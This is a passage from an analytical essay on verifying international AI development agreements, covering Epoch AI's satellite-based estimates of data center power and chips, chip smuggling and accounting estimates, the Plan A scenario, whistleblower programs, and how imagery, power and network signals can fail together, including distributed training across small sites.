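Epoch AI begins its search with announcements, news reports, social media posts, other companies' databases and its own older list of computing clusters. It first learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi, for example, from The New York Times. It also finds some sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, its analysts came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about. They prioritize the largest data centers and, with some exceptions, leave out any that opened before 2024.

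Once they have a location, the analysts examine images of the cooling equipment. They record its type, the number of units and, where they can, the number and diameter of the fans. Epoch AI has compared these features with the rated capacity of hundreds of cooling products, and its model uses the resulting relationships to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. The rest is arithmetic:

power of computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

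The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling also has to remove. Multiplying the result by peak PUE, the ratio of site power to computing power, gives the power capacity of the whole site.

One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this the model estimates 210.5 MW of cooling capacity. A permit for the building lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, or about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion. Cooling capacity should lie between the power drawn by the computing equipment and that drawn by the whole site. With Epoch AI's usual peak PUE of 1.2 for Google, this puts the computing equipment's draw between 175 and 210 MW.

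The last step, estimating the chips from the power, is less direct because Epoch AI seldom knows which chips are in a building. It infers them from estimates of what the owner has bought, assuming that chips go into service about three months after they are sold. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it would assume a mix of two generations of Google's own processors.

At Omaha's figure of roughly 1,190 watts per H100-equivalent, that building would hold 147,000 to 177,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's chips are much less efficient. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW, or about 2,100 watts each. At that rate, the same building would hold only 84,000 to 100,000. A wrong guess about the chips can therefore cause a bigger error than miscounting a fan, and the images do little to correct it.

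### How accurate the estimates are

According to manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate from Epoch AI's cooling model, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. In practice the errors have been smaller. In the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true capacity, its estimates were nearly exact. Where it had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure.

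That second range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the model after comparing it with the same reference data. A more cautious figure is that 80% of estimates of the computing equipment's power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An estimate of 100 MW would then usually mean a true value between about 70 and 140 MW. This is accurate enough to tell a 100 MW site from a 20 MW one, but not to show that an operator has exceeded a 90 MW limit.

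Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which they recognised as unrealistic for a building of that size.

Comparing several sources is the best protection against such mistakes. Epoch AI has six for Stargate Abilene, including direct reports of power capacity and its own models of the cooling and chips. These sources give estimates of 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes a similar check at Horinger. Epoch AI estimated a capacity of 286 MW from the cooling for four buildings, three of which were already running. The substation could supply 304 MW and the backup generators 230 MW.

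This agreement makes the estimate of how much power Huawei designed the buildings for more credible. It doesn't show how many chips Huawei has installed, since a half-empty building would have the same substation, generators and cooling towers. Epoch AI reduces its capacity figures for Horinger to account for a reported rack occupancy of about 76%, which can't be determined from images.

### What share of the world's AI computing the catalogue covers

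When Epoch AI launched the catalogue in November 2025, press accounts differed on what one of its figures measured. 404 Media quoted Epoch AI as saying that the data centers on its map held an estimated 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Jacobs's *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center* gave 15% as the share in obscure facilities that the researchers hadn't found.

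According to Epoch AI's launch announcement, the 13 American sites then in its catalogue held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 15 million delivered to customers. The 15% figure is the share Epoch AI had mapped, which left about 85% unmapped.

Coverage has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports 86 sites and 44% of global AI computing capacity in September 2026. The latest estimate, 46% in early December, has a wide interval partly because the map doesn't show how much capacity is missing from it. Epoch AI has to estimate the world total from chip sales, so even this figure depends on chip counts.

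Some of the missing capacity is in data centers below 100 MW, which attract less attention. Epoch AI thinks they could add up to a significant amount. Larger sites are easier to observe from outside, and the largest are getting bigger. The power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, and Epoch AI now puts Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW.

### What images added at Ajman and Colossus

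The Federation of American Scientists tested how useful images were at two sites. One is a data center that Khazna, a company in the United Arab Emirates, is building in Ajman. Khazna announced 20 data halls of 5 MW each, and the study compared the company's later announcements with images from the same period.

| Date | Khazna's announcements | What images showed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | None yet | Two fenced construction yards and some storage units |
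| October 2024 | Work has begun; the site will operate by the third quarter of 2025 | The outline of the site and the beginnings of a road |
| April 2025 | The "steel structures" are complete; the first phase is due in December 2026 | Foundations still unfinished |
| August 2025 | – | Steel frame nearly complete, with bare foundation at the eastern end |
| November 2025 | – | Roof well advanced |

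The images confirmed that work had started but contradicted the claim about the steel. The April image was taken 18 days before Khazna's press release, so it doesn't quite prove the claim false. The later images are stronger evidence against it, because they show that the frame was still incomplete in August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The images also made the original opening date implausible, and the company had moved to a later date by April.

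This result is useful for verifying declared sites, because others can check an operator's reported construction plans at little or no cost. The images couldn't show which chips Khazna would install or who would use them. Undeclared sites may be harder to recognize, since nothing in the first image suggested a data center. The analyst knew what the two yards would become only because Khazna had since announced it.

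The other case is xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, where the images were more useful in combination with documents. The images show three substations. The local utility had published the capacities of two of them, 8 MW and a planned 150 MW. The third was about as large as the second, which suggested another 150 MW. The utility later confirmed that xAI had requested 150 MW more and that a substation was under construction to supply it.

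The turbines at Colossus are a clearer example of outsiders detecting a violation. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra ones. It received approval for 15 permanent turbines in July, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Outsiders could establish the breach only by comparing the number of turbines in the photographs with the number permitted.

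Estimates from the cooling equipment were much rougher, ranging from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. Images can't show how fast the fans are turning, and they can't show the chips or what xAI is using them for.

### Telling AI data centers from other data centers

Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can be used to tell AI data centers from other data centers, and think it may be hard even to tell data centers from other industrial buildings. The first problem is serious because other data centers are so common. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that AI accounted for less than 20% of the electricity used by data centers. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz also argued in 2024 that the number, type and power consumption of chips are all difficult to determine from satellite images.

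Defenders of outside observation can reply that power and permits, used alongside images, resolve part of the ambiguity. AI chips draw far more power per square metre than ordinary servers, so a building's estimated power use and size together give some indication of whether it holds AI chips. Epoch AI reasoned this way at Horinger, where Huawei cleared land for three zones at the same time. Only two later had cooling capacity typical of AI work, so Epoch AI left the third out of its count of AI capacity.

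Backup generators may help to rule out bitcoin mines, which can usually tolerate a power cut, but this clue becomes less useful if AI sites also install less backup. Documents can sometimes settle whether a site is used for AI. For example, Crusoe, which developed the Abilene site, published the site's power capacity and number of AI chips in a report.

This reply seems right for very large sites in countries that publish permits. A building with 200 MW of dense cooling, a matching substation and an owner known to buy AI chips is very probably an AI data center. Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined state could disguise the difference in cooling, and such a state wouldn't publish the permits either. The verifier would then have only a power estimate and a building size, which can raise the probability that a site holds AI chips but can't confirm it.

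### Sites that nobody has announced

The Federation of American Scientists broadly favours satellite images in its study, but considers them poorly suited to "identifying data centers from scratch" and recommends them mainly for tracking construction at known sites. Its guidance also applies only to data centers of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones can fit into existing buildings. An operator could divide its work among many such buildings, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips.

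Epoch AI's record suggests that analysts can find sites from a weak lead. It found Amazon's buildings in Mississippi from little more than the name of a county, and it found unexpected sites in New Albany because it was searching the business park they were in. In both cases the analysts had a small area to search, and in Mississippi they knew what Amazon's buildings look like. An undeclared site with an unfamiliar design, somewhere in a large country, would be much harder to find.

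The catalogue also lists few sites in China, where a verifier might need it most. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation based on Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites then listed were in China, and attributes this to the limits of what open sources can verify. Horinger, the best documented of the Chinese sites discussed here, began with an official ceremony.

A government's own satellites could reduce this gap, but nobody outside government has measured by how much. A blind trial could measure this. Analysts would receive images and power data, but no news or permits, for a region where the organisers know of every data center, and would list the sites they suspected. The organisers could then count the data centers the analysts missed and the factories they flagged by mistake. A verifier needs both error rates, and Epoch AI's catalogue can't supply them because most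 of its entries began with a published lead.

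## The view that chip records and people should come first

Some analysts would begin with chip records and people, because a verifier that begins with satellite images has to search a whole country for buildings that may not exist. Only a few companies design AI chips, a few factories make nearly all of them, and nobody can run a large site without staff who know at least part of what it does.

Baker and colleagues make a detailed case for this approach, based on existing research and 18 expert interviews. They describe six main ways to verify an agreement and treat satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements.

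### Four subgoals and six layers

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four subgoals:

| Subgoal | What the verifier has to establish |
|---|---|
| 1A | The operator produced its declared models and their outputs in the way it claims |
| 1B | The declared models, data and code have the required properties, such as an acceptable result on a safety test |
| 2A | The operator has accounted for all use of its known AI data centers |
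| 2B | Nobody has a hidden AI data center, or a large collection of chips spread over many places, that they could use for violations |

A search for undeclared sites serves subgoal 2B.

The six layers are largely independent ways to meet these subgoals. Three rely on hardware: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence. A complete layer would include a mechanism for each subgoal, so it could verify compliance without the other five.

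Satellite images don't meet that standard because they contribute mainly to 2B, and they help little even there if the chips are spread across many ordinary buildings. Images could still be the best way to find a single large site, but that is a narrower task than the one Baker and colleagues set for a layer.

Much of the hardware has only been proposed. Baker and colleagues expect that operators will be able to get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress, whereas the layers based on people could give some assurance with little preparation. Hardware is also particularly hard to use against hidden sites, because a power meter can monitor only chips the verifier has already found. Built-in security features might make a hidden chip keep a record of its work, but states may have to replace insecure chips first. For now, a verifier that takes this approach to hidden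 sites has to depend on chip records and people.

### Protecting the weakest subgoal

A rational cheat picks the route where detection is least likely, so extra protection for one subgoal doesn't make up for a weakness in another. Suppose a verifier would detect 90% of false claims about models (1A), 90% of false test results (1B), 80% of unreported work at known data centers (2A) and 30% of hidden sites (2B). An operator that knows these rates will build a hidden site and have a 70% chance of going undetected.

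If the verifier installs a second kind of sensor at known data centers and raises its detection rate for 2A to 95%, the operator's chance of avoiding detection is still 70%. If it instead spends the money on a whistleblower program that raises the detection rate for 2B to 50%, the operator's chance falls to 50%.

The Swiss cheese comparison leaves this out because it has only one stack of slices. Here the operator can choose among four stacks, and adding a slice to one does not make the other three harder to get through.

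This reasoning assumes that the operator knows the detection rates and that every kind of violation takes about the same time and money. Building a secret data center takes far more of both than misreporting work at an existing one, so some operators might cheat at a declared site even if detection were more likely there. Weak channels may also deter an operator that overestimates them.

### Counting the missing chips

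Chip accounting uses production and sales records to estimate how many chips are missing. The verifier adds up the chips that a country has made or imported, subtracts those that have left the country or broken down, and then subtracts those that inspectors have located. Here is an invented example:

| Step | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Domestic production and imports | 2,000,000 |
| Exports, broken chips and scrap | −100,000 |
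| Chips that inspectors have located | −1,750,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 150,000 |

The missing chips would need 150 to 225 MW, at 1 to 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent including cooling. They could be in one very large site, 15 sites of 10,000 chips each, or 1,500 rooms of 100 chips each.

The total limits how much there is to find, although the verifier can't tell from it which of these to look for. In the earlier ranking example, a verifier that didn't know how many training sites existed couldn't estimate how many were on its list of 57 buildings. With 150,000 H100-equivalents missing, there can be at most 15 hidden sites of 10,000 or more. If inspectors found one with 140,000, there could be at most one other.

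The estimate is sensitive to errors because it is a small difference between large numbers. If the verifier knows production and imports only to within 5%, the number of missing chips could be from 50,000 to 250,000, and the power they need from 50 to 375 MW. The power also depends on the type of chip. If the missing chips were as inefficient as those at Huawei's Horinger campus, 150,000 H100-equivalents would need about 315 MW.

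Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses press reports to describe a case of missing chips at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s and would need roughly 110 to 165 MW. The discrepancy doesn't prove that anyone smuggled them, and Epoch AI's calculations allow for the possibility that none reached China.

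### Estimating how many chips smugglers moved

Smuggling makes any count of imported chips uncertain, because a verifier can't add up imports that nobody recorded. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, which would be about a third of China's total computing capacity. The 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

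Epoch AI estimates chip smuggling in two ways. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain ("diversion" in Epoch AI's terms) and then reach a user in China ("resale"), so estimates of the two should roughly agree.

To estimate chip diversion, Epoch AI first adds up allegations from indictments and press investigations, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Almost 90% of these come from two cases, Megaspeed and the server maker Supermicro. Epoch AI lowers the figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raises it to account for undiscovered smuggling.

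The result depends heavily on what share of diverted chips has been detected. Epoch AI uses a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, a 10% share would imply a total of 1.5 million, while an 80% share would imply only about 190,000. Epoch AI has no direct measurement of this share, so it relies partly on figures of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects investigators to do better with chips than with some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender can also expose earlier shipments.

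To estimate resale, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025. It assumes a typical seller sells about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and it adds an allowance for buyers who import chips themselves.

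| Estimate | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging simulated results, with more weight on diversion because indictments give specific quantities. It acknowledges that the averaging itself narrows the interval. That narrowing is justified only to the extent that the two estimates' errors are independent. Even so, the top of the interval is more than five times the bottom, and the corresponding power range is about 290 to 2,400 MW.

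Agreement with other estimates is weaker support than it looks. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases to a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's resale calculation borrows from that work, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* starts from it to reach 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. A mistake in the CNAS estimate could therefore affect all three.

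An estimate of smuggling also doesn't reveal where the chips are. Selling them isn't illegal in China, so a company could install them in a data center that is already publicly known.

### Estimating China's total

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimated how much AI computing capacity China has in all. Its supply-side article adds up four sources:

| Source | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
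|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Remote use of chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

About 1.8 million H100-equivalents are therefore in China, and the rest are in foreign data centers that Chinese customers use remotely. Legal purchases are the easiest to estimate because the sellers are public companies. One piece of news can change the smuggling estimate a great deal. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro allegations.

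A companion article by Nick Corvino estimated how much computing Chinese companies need to train their models and run them for customers. The two analysts compared results only after finishing, and both had arrived at roughly 2.8 million. ChinaTalk took this as a sign that they might be on the right track, but is confident in the number only to within an order of magnitude. With that much uncertainty, the close match is probably partly luck.

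A verifier probably couldn't find a secret project with 100,000 H100-equivalents by comparing the two kinds of estimate. The project's chips would be counted in the supply but, if nobody outside knew about its models, not in the demand. That gap would be less than 4% of China's total, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in the supply-side estimate.

### How much could stay hidden under Plan A

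AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends an agreement called Plan A that would delay superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and put them all in data centers that both countries could audit.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post whose author wrote parts of the scenario, the group thinks it could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centers too large to hide easily, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

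In its supplement on covert projects, the AI Futures Project gives a range instead. It supposes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement. By the time the agreement begins, China could have hidden between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The 98.5% figure is therefore close to the pessimistic end of the range. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently and that China is equally competent at hiding chips.

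Those percentages are shares of the world's capacity. Astral Codex Ten also applies the 98.5% to China's chips alone, which is much more optimistic. By ChinaTalk's figures, chips in China made up about 9% of a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents. If that share was the same when the agreement began, hiding 1.4% of the world's capacity would mean hiding about 15% of China's, and American auditors would know the location of only about 85% of China's capacity.

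The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. In the version with a covert project, the project has about 500,000. At 440 watts each, the efficiency that Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028, these would need about 220 MW. Outside observers would have a good chance of noticing a single site that large.

The supplement's range covers only what China could hide at the start, and Plan A allows many years to detect it after that. The AI Futures Project expects a covert project to advance slowly because it would have so little of the world's computing capacity. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that it would take more than a decade before such a project could give China a decisive advantage.

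In the scenario, both governments are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, because they have better lie detectors and can verify AI work without exposing private data. The group thinks a project of that size would very likely be discovered even without these technologies, but it is less sure of this. Its members had different intuitions about covert projects, and the group still considers this part of the plan very uncertain.

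The benefit of extra time depends on how likely detection is each year. With a 10% chance each year, the verifier would have about a 65% chance of finding the project within ten years, rising to about 89% with a 20% yearly chance. These estimates are too optimistic because they treat each year as independent. A project that has stayed secret for five years is probably better hidden than average, so its chance of discovery in the sixth year would be lower.

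### How many people know

Whistleblower programs are relatively simple and have precedents, but Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden site independently has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one person reports it is then about 10% if 100 people know, 63% if 1,000 know, and 95% if 3,000 know. If each person's chance is only 0.01%, the chance with 1,000 people falls to about 10%.

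These numbers include only people who understand what the site is for. Abilene had around 3,000 workers at one point, but an electrician at a secret site might reasonably believe that it was an ordinary data center. A government could also threaten anyone who talks, which would reduce everyone's chance of reporting at the same time. Baker and colleagues therefore consider how to protect whistleblowers from the state. They also want the programs to have a narrow scope and keep reports out of public view.

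A tip can be very useful because it may name a particular building. If similar tips have been right half the time, the odds that the building is a training site are 1 to 1. In the earlier example, the verifier needed flags from imagery, power and network data to reach the same odds. But a verifier may have few past tips from which to estimate how often such tips are right.

Formal interviews could expose a violation if staff give inconsistent accounts, although well-prepared staff might not. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them. The Federation of American Scientists (2021) described a report on detecting the intentions of covert combatants, which found that most of the biometric technologies it reviewed were unproven for detecting deception and none were mature. The report is several years old, and judging a combatant's intentions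 is harder than judging whether an engineer is lying about a building, but the findings are still a reason for caution about Plan A's reliance on better lie detectors.

Intelligence services can recruit informants or intercept communications without the other state's consent. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that human sources will become more valuable as AI makes technical collection cheaper and disinformation more common. Officers would need trusted people to corroborate what their sensors detect. Baker and colleagues point out that third parties have difficulty checking intelligence findings, which is a drawback for agreements between several countries.

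### The case for starting with outside observation

Defenders of outside observation can reply that their methods already work without a treaty. Epoch AI has mapped a large share of the world's AI computing capacity from outside, while most of the proposed hardware doesn't exist yet. Intelligence services also operate without a treaty, but they can't count on having an informant at the right site.

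Chip records need far more cooperation. A verifier would want a chain of custody for every chip, meaning a continuous record of who held it and where, from the factory to the data center. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A would require factories, buyers and data centers to register and accept inspections, and buyers to get permission to resell chips. The post compares this to American controls on medicines such as Xanax, which it describes as fairly light. But those controls operate within one country, and Plan A would need China to accept similar ones. Semafor's *View* compares the political cooperation in the plan to a fairy tale.

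Existing chips are harder to track, because many have already changed hands without anyone keeping a complete record. Even legitimate companies may not share what they know. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what percentage of their computing served companies headquartered in China, and none would say.

Some existing records are false. In written testimony to a US House committee, Gregory Allen cited an investigation by The Information which found that smugglers had falsified the identities of servers before an inspection. A match between chips and records may therefore be misleading unless inspectors can authenticate the chips themselves.

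Investigations can also come too late. The US government put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to one customer long before it made its allegations public. Investigators can still count chips that went missing a year earlier, but by then an operator could have finished a months-long training run.

Old chips would become less important if states started tracking new ones soon. If the world total grew from 20 million H100-equivalents to the 200 million in Plan A's scenario, the chips that existed at the start would make up at most 10% of the new total. But 10% is still a lot of computing, and every year without tracking adds to the number of chips with incomplete records.

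Some proposals use both approaches. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would combine audits of chip suppliers with satellite and power analysis, inspections and whistleblowers to enforce a halt to superintelligence development. In the worked example, such a verifier would know from chip records that it was looking for 150 to 225 MW. It could first look for a single site that large, which images and power data have the best chance of finding. If it found none, it would have more reason to suspect many smaller sites, where images help least and it would depend more on informants.

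## The view that the signals can fail together

Combining channels helps only if their errors differ. For the 10,000 buildings, the verifier assumed that the three channels were conditionally independent, and so could multiply their likelihood ratios and give a building with all three flags an even chance of being a training site. Sceptics doubt that real channels are conditionally independent.

Images and power data are the clearest case of signals that can fail together, because they largely measure the same thing. The more electricity a data center uses, the more cooling it needs, so Epoch AI can estimate a site's power from images of its cooling equipment.

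Channels can fail together in two ways. Several may flag the same ordinary building (a shared false alarm), which wastes inspections, or miss the same training site (a shared miss), which leaves violations undetected.

### Ordinary buildings that look right in several channels

Bitcoin mines and ordinary data centers both have rows of fans outside and a heavy electrical load day and night. Either can look like a training site in images, and the power data will then seem to confirm that it is one.

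Koopmanschap and Barten call the two channels independent, but their lists of lookalikes overlap. For a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 1 MW, they list hospitals, hotels and supermarkets both as buildings with similar chillers and as customers with similar electrical loads. An analyst who has mistaken a hospital for a data center of that size can't correct the error by looking at its electricity use.

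In the example, imagery wrongly flags about 500 ordinary buildings. If the channels are independent, power data flag 10% of those, or 50, and network data flag 10% of the 50, or 5. But if most of the 500 are facilities such as bitcoin mines and ordinary data centers, and 80% of the 500 draw heavy power, about 400 remain after the power check, and network data flag 40 of those. In both cases, 5 training sites have all three flags, so the chance that a building with all three is a training site falls from 1 in 2 to about 1 in 9.

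| Share of imagery's false alarms that power data also flag | Ordinary buildings with all three flags | Chance that a building with all three flags is a training site |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 5 | 1 in 2 |
| 20% | 10 | 1 in 3 |
| 50% | 25 | 1 in 6 |
| 80% | 40 | 1 in 9 |

If the power data also flag 80% of the buildings that imagery wrongly flagged, they are useless for checking imagery's results. They flag 80% of the training sites that imagery found too, so a power flag is equally likely at either kind of building and its likelihood ratio is 1 instead of 8. After these two channels, the verifier has about 407 buildings to consider instead of 57, with the same 7 training sites among them.

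This would not show up in the channels' separate error rates. Power data could still flag 10% of all ordinary buildings, or about 1,000, but imagery would also have flagged 400 of them. A verifier that had tested each channel carefully but separately would overstate the final odds by a factor of eight.

Analysts can also create shared false alarms by interpreting every source in light of the same mistaken belief, as happened with Iraq in 2002–2003.

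### Sites that escape several channels for one reason

The lenient rule, which lists any building with at least one flag, missed only 0.6% of training sites in the original example. If 5% of training sites were invisible to every channel and the other 95% were as easy to detect as before, the miss rate would be 5% + 95% × 0.6%, or about 5.6%. Adding a fourth channel that could not detect the invisible sites either, but detected half of the rest, would lower the miss rate only to 5.3%, and no number of such channels could bring it below 5%.

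The shared blind spot matters most for the unflagged buildings, which the verifier sets aside. It raises the chance that at least one of them is a training site from about 6% to about 44%, even though each training site still has a 94% chance of being flagged.

Small size is one likely cause of signals failing together. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis shows that images and power data become less useful over the same range of sizes. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has unusually large cooling towers for its size. Its 10 MW load is visible in a utility's records, although bitcoin mines, smelters and large campuses have similar loads. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container. It uses a kind of air conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings, and its load of about 100 kW is similar to those of millions of other customers. Koopmanschap and Barten's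 estimate that satellites start to fail at around 10 MW rests on Clymer's test alone, and the four sites that his program missed were between 0.5 and 3.2 MW.

As chips become more efficient, more sites fall into that range. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. After five years at that rate, new chips equivalent to 10,000 H100s would need roughly 1 MW instead of 10 MW.

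Documents miss some sites too. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI as expecting some data centers to be so obscure that no news report, rumour or existing database mentions them. If analysts use documents to decide where to point a satellite, they will miss those sites in the images as well. The Federation of American Scientists' view that images add independent information is reasonable for checking listed sites, but much less so for finding unlisted ones.

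The 5% in the example also depends on sites being invisible by accident. An operator that knows what kind of site the channels miss can choose to build only that kind. In that case, the relevant figure is how much training it could do at those sites.

### Training split across many small sites

Developers prefer to keep their chips in one place, but methods that let sites exchange results less often make it easier to split a training run among them. The sites that trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025).

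*Beyond Training* (2026) warns that distributed training can make the computing and bandwidth at each site indistinguishable from those of non-AI work. Images, power data and network data would all become weaker evidence for the same reason. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that if distributed training continues to scale, the largest training runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade. It also cites Mueller's argument that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which Mueller thinks is at best unrealistic.

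In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026), who works at MIRI, simulates an operator that has up to two years and ordinary internet connections. Every site stays within 16 H100-equivalents, the strictest reporting limit that anyone has proposed. The simulation estimates the cheapest hardware with which the operator could exceed three limits on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

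| Limit (operations) | Where it comes from | Sites | Hardware cost | Operations needed for an equally good model at one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues in 2025 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Each site would need only about 16 to 24 kW, at the 1 to 1.5 kW per H100-equivalent used earlier. Rahman concludes that heat and power monitoring wouldn't detect sites below the reporting limit, and that a verifier who found one might be unable to prove it was part of a larger training run.

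Rahman estimates that spreading a training run of 10²⁵ operations across small sites makes the hardware cost about three times as much as it would at a single site. More of the computation is wasted as the number of sites rises, partly because combining results from many separate groups of chips is inefficient. Small sites also have little memory, so the operator has to train a smaller model for much longer than is efficient. In the last row, an operator spends $3.8 billion and gets a model that a conventional developer could match with about a fifth of the operations.

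These results are simulated, and the upper rows of the table are better supported than the last. The largest published run of this type, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about half the lowest limit. Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model training in parallel, then extrapolated to up to 250 times as many. He considers the finding that distributed training can exceed existing and proposed limits robust, but the exact figures above 10²⁶ substantially uncertain.

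Chip records wouldn't necessarily make up for what the other signals miss. The 34 sites in the second row would hold 544 chips in total, less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China. No count of missing chips is accurate enough to detect so few. The 4,706 sites in the third row would need about 75,000 chips, which a careful count might detect.

Rahman judges existing technical countermeasures insufficient, but concludes that a verifier could regain the ability to monitor distributed training by combining chip registries with whistleblower programs, short-notice inspections and conventional intelligence. He bases this conclusion on his qualitative ratings of each measure, not on the simulation.

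### Channels with different causes

The obvious answer to the sceptics is to add sources of evidence that don't depend on a site's size or heat. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programs and a chain of custody for chips could be effective even if an operator split its work over relatively small clusters.

Such channels can also help with shared false alarms. Bitcoin mines use a different kind of chip, so chip delivery records should separate them from AI data centers even if images and power data can't. Suppose that these records flag 90% of training sites and 5% of ordinary buildings, including ordinary buildings that the other channels wrongly flag. In the reworked example, 45 buildings have all three flags. Checking them against delivery records would leave about 4.5 training sites and 2 ordinary buildings, so the chance that a listed building is a training site would rise from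 1 in 9 to about 70%. Data centers that run AI models without training any would still be hard to exclude, since they receive the same chips.

Physical channels can have different causes too. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes how satellites tracked warm water from a 5,900 MW nuclear plant in South Korea for up to 100 km. The heat from an underwater data center could be much harder to detect. But optical and radar satellites can detect its construction and installation, and radar also works through cloud.

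An operator might instead rent chips from several cloud companies and divide the work so that each sees only a small job. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* predicts that this would be difficult to detect unless the companies share information. Seferis and Fist are more optimistic in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, where they derive a possible detection method from assumptions about cloud providers' capabilities that they consider realistic. Their method applies only to rented chips, because an operator that owns its hardware has no cloud provider that could detect the work.

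A hostile government is a harder problem than a private operator because it can interfere with many channels at once. It can stop publishing permits, withhold utility records and threaten staff who might talk. Rahman rates the effectiveness of whistleblower programs as high against private operators but low against states. The rating for a chip registry with location checks drops from high to medium, and the rating for short-notice inspections is medium against both.

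Published tests of this reply cover only sites that analysts already knew about. For example, Epoch AI's six sources agreed about Stargate Abilene, but that doesn't show how often the same mix of sources would find an unknown site or correctly rule out one that isn't used for AI training.

### Measuring the dependence

A verifier doesn't need independent channels if it knows how they are related. In the reworked example, it could change the likelihood ratio for power from 8 to the correct value of 1 for buildings that imagery had flagged. Ranking the buildings by these corrected ratios would still be the best method available, although the list would be longer.

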